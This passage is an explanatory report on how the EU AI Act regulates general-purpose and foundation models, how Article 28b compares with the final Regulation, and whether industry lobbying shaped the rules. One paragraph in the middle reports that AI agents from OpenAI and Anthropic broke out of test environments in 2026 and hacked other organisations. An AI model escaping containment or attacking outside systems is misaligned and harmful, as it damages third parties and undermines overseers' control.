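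The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". It places basic duties on providers of all such models and further duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Duty in Article 28b | Fate in Regulation 2024/1689 | Detail |
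|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Systemic-risk models only | Covers large-scale risks in the EU |
| Data governance | Dropped | Providers document their data instead |
| Interpretability, corrigibility and other model properties | Mostly dropped | Testing and cybersecurity remain for systemic-risk models |
| Energy efficiency | Dropped | Providers document energy consumption instead |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Kept for all models | Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt |
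| Quality management system | Dropped | |
| Registration in the EU database | Dropped | Providers of systemic-risk models notify the Commission |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Kept | Applies to AI systems rather than models |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Dropped | |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Kept for all models | Covers all training content |

The final copyright rules are broader than the Parliament's. Article 53, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to publish a summary of the content used for training, whether or not it is protected by copyright. The Parliament's version would have made them separate protected material from the rest. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs. The copyright rules apply to open-source models too,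 though these are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Article 28b had not required this.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

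The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The final Act allows larger fines than the Parliament had proposed for foundation models, although it dropped several of the duties in the Parliament's text.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the starting date for general-purpose models. The rules for Annex III uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In the recruitment example, the large firm may therefore already have to document its model for the start-up, while the start-up's own high-risk duties are still a year away. If the start-up launches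 its tool before December 2027, those duties will generally apply only if it later changes the design significantly.

The amending law also restored a small part of the Parliament's rule on illegal content. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards against it.

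The Commission's first major enforcement case may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

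The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), gives this view some support, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Article 28b had likewise required providers to reduce risks throughout development.

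## Who lobbied over the foundation-model rules, and did it change them?

Large American technology companies lobbied against duties for the makers of general-purpose AI, while AI researchers and digital-rights groups argued for these duties. Each side got part of what it wanted in Article 28b. Companies and their associations met MEPs far more often than civil-society groups did, but there is no direct evidence that these meetings led the Parliament to drop the high-risk label.

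### What the industry asked for

The companies wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI and to put the duties on whoever chose the use. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) gives the example of a restaurant that uses a text analytics service to find positive customer reviews, which carries little risk. Using the same service to scan job applicants' CVs for key words might affect the applicants' fundamental rights. Microsoft therefore suggested adding a "deployer" role to the Act for the company that puts a system to use.

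On 27 September 2022, while the Council was drafting rules for general-purpose AI, ten industry associations led by BSA, the business software trade association, urged the EU institutions to reject such rules altogether (BSA 2022). They argued that the rules would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI. They also expected the rules to harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

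Google told the offices of EU commissioners in the summer of 2022 that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves, according to *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023). Microsoft co-signed a letter that year arguing that the maker of general-purpose software cannot anticipate everything others will build on it. The US government made a similar case to the Council's Czech presidency, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

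Other industries lobbied too. ACEA, which represents carmakers, was one of fourteen organisations that signed a paper urging the Parliament not to move too far from the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*.

Small firms disagreed about what was in their interest. The European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter promoted by BSA, and that it had advised those members not to. If model makers had no duties, the small companies building on their models would have to do more of the compliance work. But Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter. It replied that it formed its positions with its start-up members, and that the rules would cover many European start-ups as well.

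### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. TIME magazine made the paper public in June 2023, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

OpenAI wrote that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI would not support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who used the model to suggest wording for job adverts.

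OpenAI expected to qualify for the Council's exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses. But the exemption did not cover providers with reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this could discourage companies from looking for misuse, since a company that never checked would have no reason to expect it. This is a fair criticism of the wording. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

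OpenAI also objected to the rapporteurs' entry on text that falsely appears to be written by a person. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E could in theory produce content covered by the draft report, so OpenAI feared both would count as "inherently high-risk". It wanted lawmakers to rely on the transparency rules in Article 52 instead, and to amend them if necessary. Providers might then have to watermark content, for example, or be able to confirm that their system had generated it.

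OpenAI's other requests in the paper were narrower. It wanted the high-risk entries on education and employment to focus on systems that make decisions about people, and it did not want safety updates to trigger a new conformity assessment.

Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI accepted transparency rules and proposed conditions for its exemption. But it also asked to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, and its argument relied largely on safeguards it had designed itself.

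### What researchers and civil-society groups asked for

In April 2023, AI experts published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), a brief calling for duties on the original developers of general-purpose AI. It had 57 signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Amba Kak headed the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. Like the industry's campaign, the discussions behind the brief began before ChatGPT's release, one of its authors told Hendrix (2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*).

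The experts argued that some dangers are present in a model whatever people use it for. A language model may produce hate speech, or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from its training data. A company that builds a product on the model usually cannot inspect or change that data, so the experts wanted the law to cover data collection, development and testing as well as the final use.

They rejected the Council's exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses, arguing that a standard disclaimer would let large developers pass all the responsibility to companies with less money and less access to the model. They compared such disclaimers to online privacy notices, from which people rarely learn much about how companies use their data.

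Gebru and colleagues also wanted a broad definition of general-purpose AI. Their example was statistical models that organisations can adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or allocate welfare benefits. A law focused on chatbots and image generators would not cover these models.

As the industry said, a model's maker cannot test in advance whether every future recruitment tool will treat applicants fairly. But the other side also had a point, because the maker can check its training data for bias or private information without knowing who the customers will be. Most of the duties in Article 28b could likewise be met without knowing the customers, which may be one reason why negotiators with different views could accept them.

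Civil-society groups were still dissatisfied with the result. Sarah Chander of the network European Digital Rights complained that the Parliament's position covered foundation models only "to a limited extent" and was much narrower than its earlier work on general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute recommended in *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the law treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI.

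### How often lobbyists met MEPs

The most detailed figures come from *Byte by byte* by Corporate Europe Observatory, a self-described "research and campaign group" that works to reduce corporate influence on EU policy. Its conclusions therefore need some caution, but it explains its counting method and used records that MEPs had published themselves.

Parltrack collected these records for the group on 12 October 2023. The group counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and classified the lobbyists from public information. It found:

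| Meetings on AI registered by MEPs in 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| All meetings up to 12 October | 277 |
| Before the Parliament's vote in June | 225 |
| In March alone | 67 |
| With industry and trade associations, up to 12 October | 185 |

Industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of the meetings, compared with 56% in 2019–2022, and civil-society groups for about one in ten. In March, the American Chamber of Commerce had seven registered meetings, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. MEPs registered nearly twice as many AI meetings that month as the monthly average of about 35 for the rest of the period before the June vote.

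The count covers meetings about AI in general, so some may have concerned facial recognition, medical devices or a different law instead of foundation models. The March peak may reflect the proposal on general-purpose AI that the rapporteurs presented on 14 March, or the vote that the committees had originally planned for that month, since lobbyists tend to be busy before a vote.

The register of MEPs' meetings is incomplete. According to Schyns, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings, and reporting was voluntary for most other MEPs. Some who had to report did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. In the Observatory's earlier count, which ran to January 2023, no MEP from the far-right ID group had reported any meeting on AI.

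MEPs' assistants did not have to report meetings with lobbyists. One assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants and political advisers, because those staff do the drafting. The register therefore probably understates the amount of lobbying, but it is unclear whether it overstates or understates the industry's share.

The register also doesn't show what people discussed, and the public cannot obtain this from MEPs through freedom of information requests. But Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, described her meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", while members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments. Her account confirms that the companies lobbied MEPs on the substance of the rules, but her group was among the least likely to agree with them.

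### Did lobbying narrow the text?

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have succeeded. It wrote that in the months after the lobbying peaked in March, the Parliament moved away from applying high-risk requirements to all general-purpose AI and instead proposed duties for foundation models.

This overstates what the Parliament had already accepted. The rapporteurs' February entry covered certain text generators, and their March proposal applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI more widely. The political groups had agreed to neither, so at most lobbyists helped defeat a proposal from the rapporteurs.

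The meeting figures are evidence of contact between lobbyists and MEPs. Showing influence would require evidence that MEPs would have written a different text without the lobbying. A match between a company's demands and the final text is not enough, because MEPs may have reached the same view for their own reasons.

The timing of the changes and their match with OpenAI's position give the group's argument some support. By 26 April, soon after the busiest month of lobbying, the rapporteurs had deleted the entry that OpenAI wanted to scrap. "They got what they asked for," Chander told Perrigo. An OpenAI spokesperson also told TIME that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

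The white paper is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, and Perrigo does not report that MEPs received it. Five months later, the rapporteurs still put the disputed entry into their February draft. OpenAI may have made the same argument to MEPs more successfully in 2023, when it had seven registered meetings with them, but no public record shows this.

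The Parliament's text of June 2023 also met some demands from the other side:

| Demand | Made by | Result in the Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat AI as high-risk because its text appears human | OpenAI | Met |
| Leave general-purpose AI out of the Act | Industry associations | Not met |
| Exempt makers that exclude high-risk uses and address misuse | OpenAI | Not met |
| Put duties on the original developers | Gebru and colleagues | Met for foundation models |
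| Do not let developers escape through a disclaimer | Gebru and colleagues | Met for foundation models |
| Cover a broad range of general-purpose AI | Gebru and colleagues | Mostly not met |

Agreement does not prove influence, and the rules matched the researchers' position at least as closely as the companies'. The researchers had also published their brief about a week before the new draft circulated on 20 April.

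The main reason to doubt the group's inference is that the high-risk label already had opponents in the Parliament. Schyns's report describes amendments MEPs had tabled in 2022. The Greens and The Left wanted AI systems with indeterminate uses to be high-risk. A Renew amendment would have limited original providers' duties to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EPP proposed a limited assessment that added risk management, data governance and transparency, and the ECR wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such.

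The EPP's list resembles several of the duties in Article 28b, although it dates from before ChatGPT. The left-wing groups (the S&D, the Greens and The Left) also could not have imposed the high-risk label without votes from Renew or the EPP, because they had only 40 of the 102 MEPs who took part in the committee vote. Some of those votes might have come from Renew, since its member Tudorache had co-written the rapporteurs' proposals.

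MEPs could also see without being lobbied that the February entry was too broad. Axel Voss of the EPP said that it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", and outside critics had pointed to harmless writing tools as examples.

However, lobbying may have shaped these views earlier. By January 2023, MEPs had registered 1,012 meetings on AI since 2019, and Google had the most, with 28. The EPP and Renew accounted for 61% of the industry's meetings. Companies may have persuaded these MEPs, or they may have sought out MEPs who already agreed with them.

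Parliament's text included duties that companies disliked, which is further evidence that industry did not simply get its way. In the autumn of 2023, Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach" but asked negotiators to remove the copyright summary and the references to independent experts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google also opposed the copyright clause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in May that the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the remark.

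The removal of compulsory external audits between March and April may be more likely to reflect industry influence than the removal of the high-risk label. Companies had long preferred to assess their own systems, and this change suited that preference. But as with the label, there is another explanation, since the Parliament said that auditing methods were still immature, and Gebru and colleagues also wrote that no stable standard of evaluation existed.

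Corporate Europe Observatory also wrote in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the web page for its February 2023 report, that a "lobby blitz" had led the Parliament and the Council to postpone the question of general-purpose AI. Three months later, the Parliament's committees approved ten duties for foundation models, so if lobbying did cause the postponement, its effect in the Parliament did not last long.

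Lobbying probably strengthened the opposition to the high-risk label, but that opposition might well have prevailed without it. Drafts with named authors, or negotiators' accounts of why they changed their minds, could settle the question.

### Later research on influence

Later publications have not tested the claim directly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (November 2023) states that Google, Microsoft and others influenced the EU's position on general-purpose AI, but it relies on Schyns's report for this point, so it is not independent confirmation.

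Older research on EU lobbying gives some reason to doubt that business usually wins. LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) summarised a study that compared what lobbyists wanted with what the EU adopted. Business was on average less successful than citizen groups, even when the study controlled for factors such as media attention and the number of allies. The full study, *When and why does business lose*, found that this tendency was stronger where there was more conflict and where the Parliament had more power. It explained that business often defends the status quo against proposals for change.

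Article 28b fits this pattern, since the Parliament was adding duties that business had opposed. But the study covers earlier laws, and two previous studies had found no difference between the types of group. It also counts a group as successful if the outcome matches what the group wanted, whether or not the group influenced it.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the negotiations after June. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" by persuading the French and German governments to resist requirements for general-purpose AI. France, Germany and Italy did oppose binding rules for foundation models in autumn 2023. But Mistral was founded only in May 2023, so its lobbying cannot explain the changes MEPs made in April.
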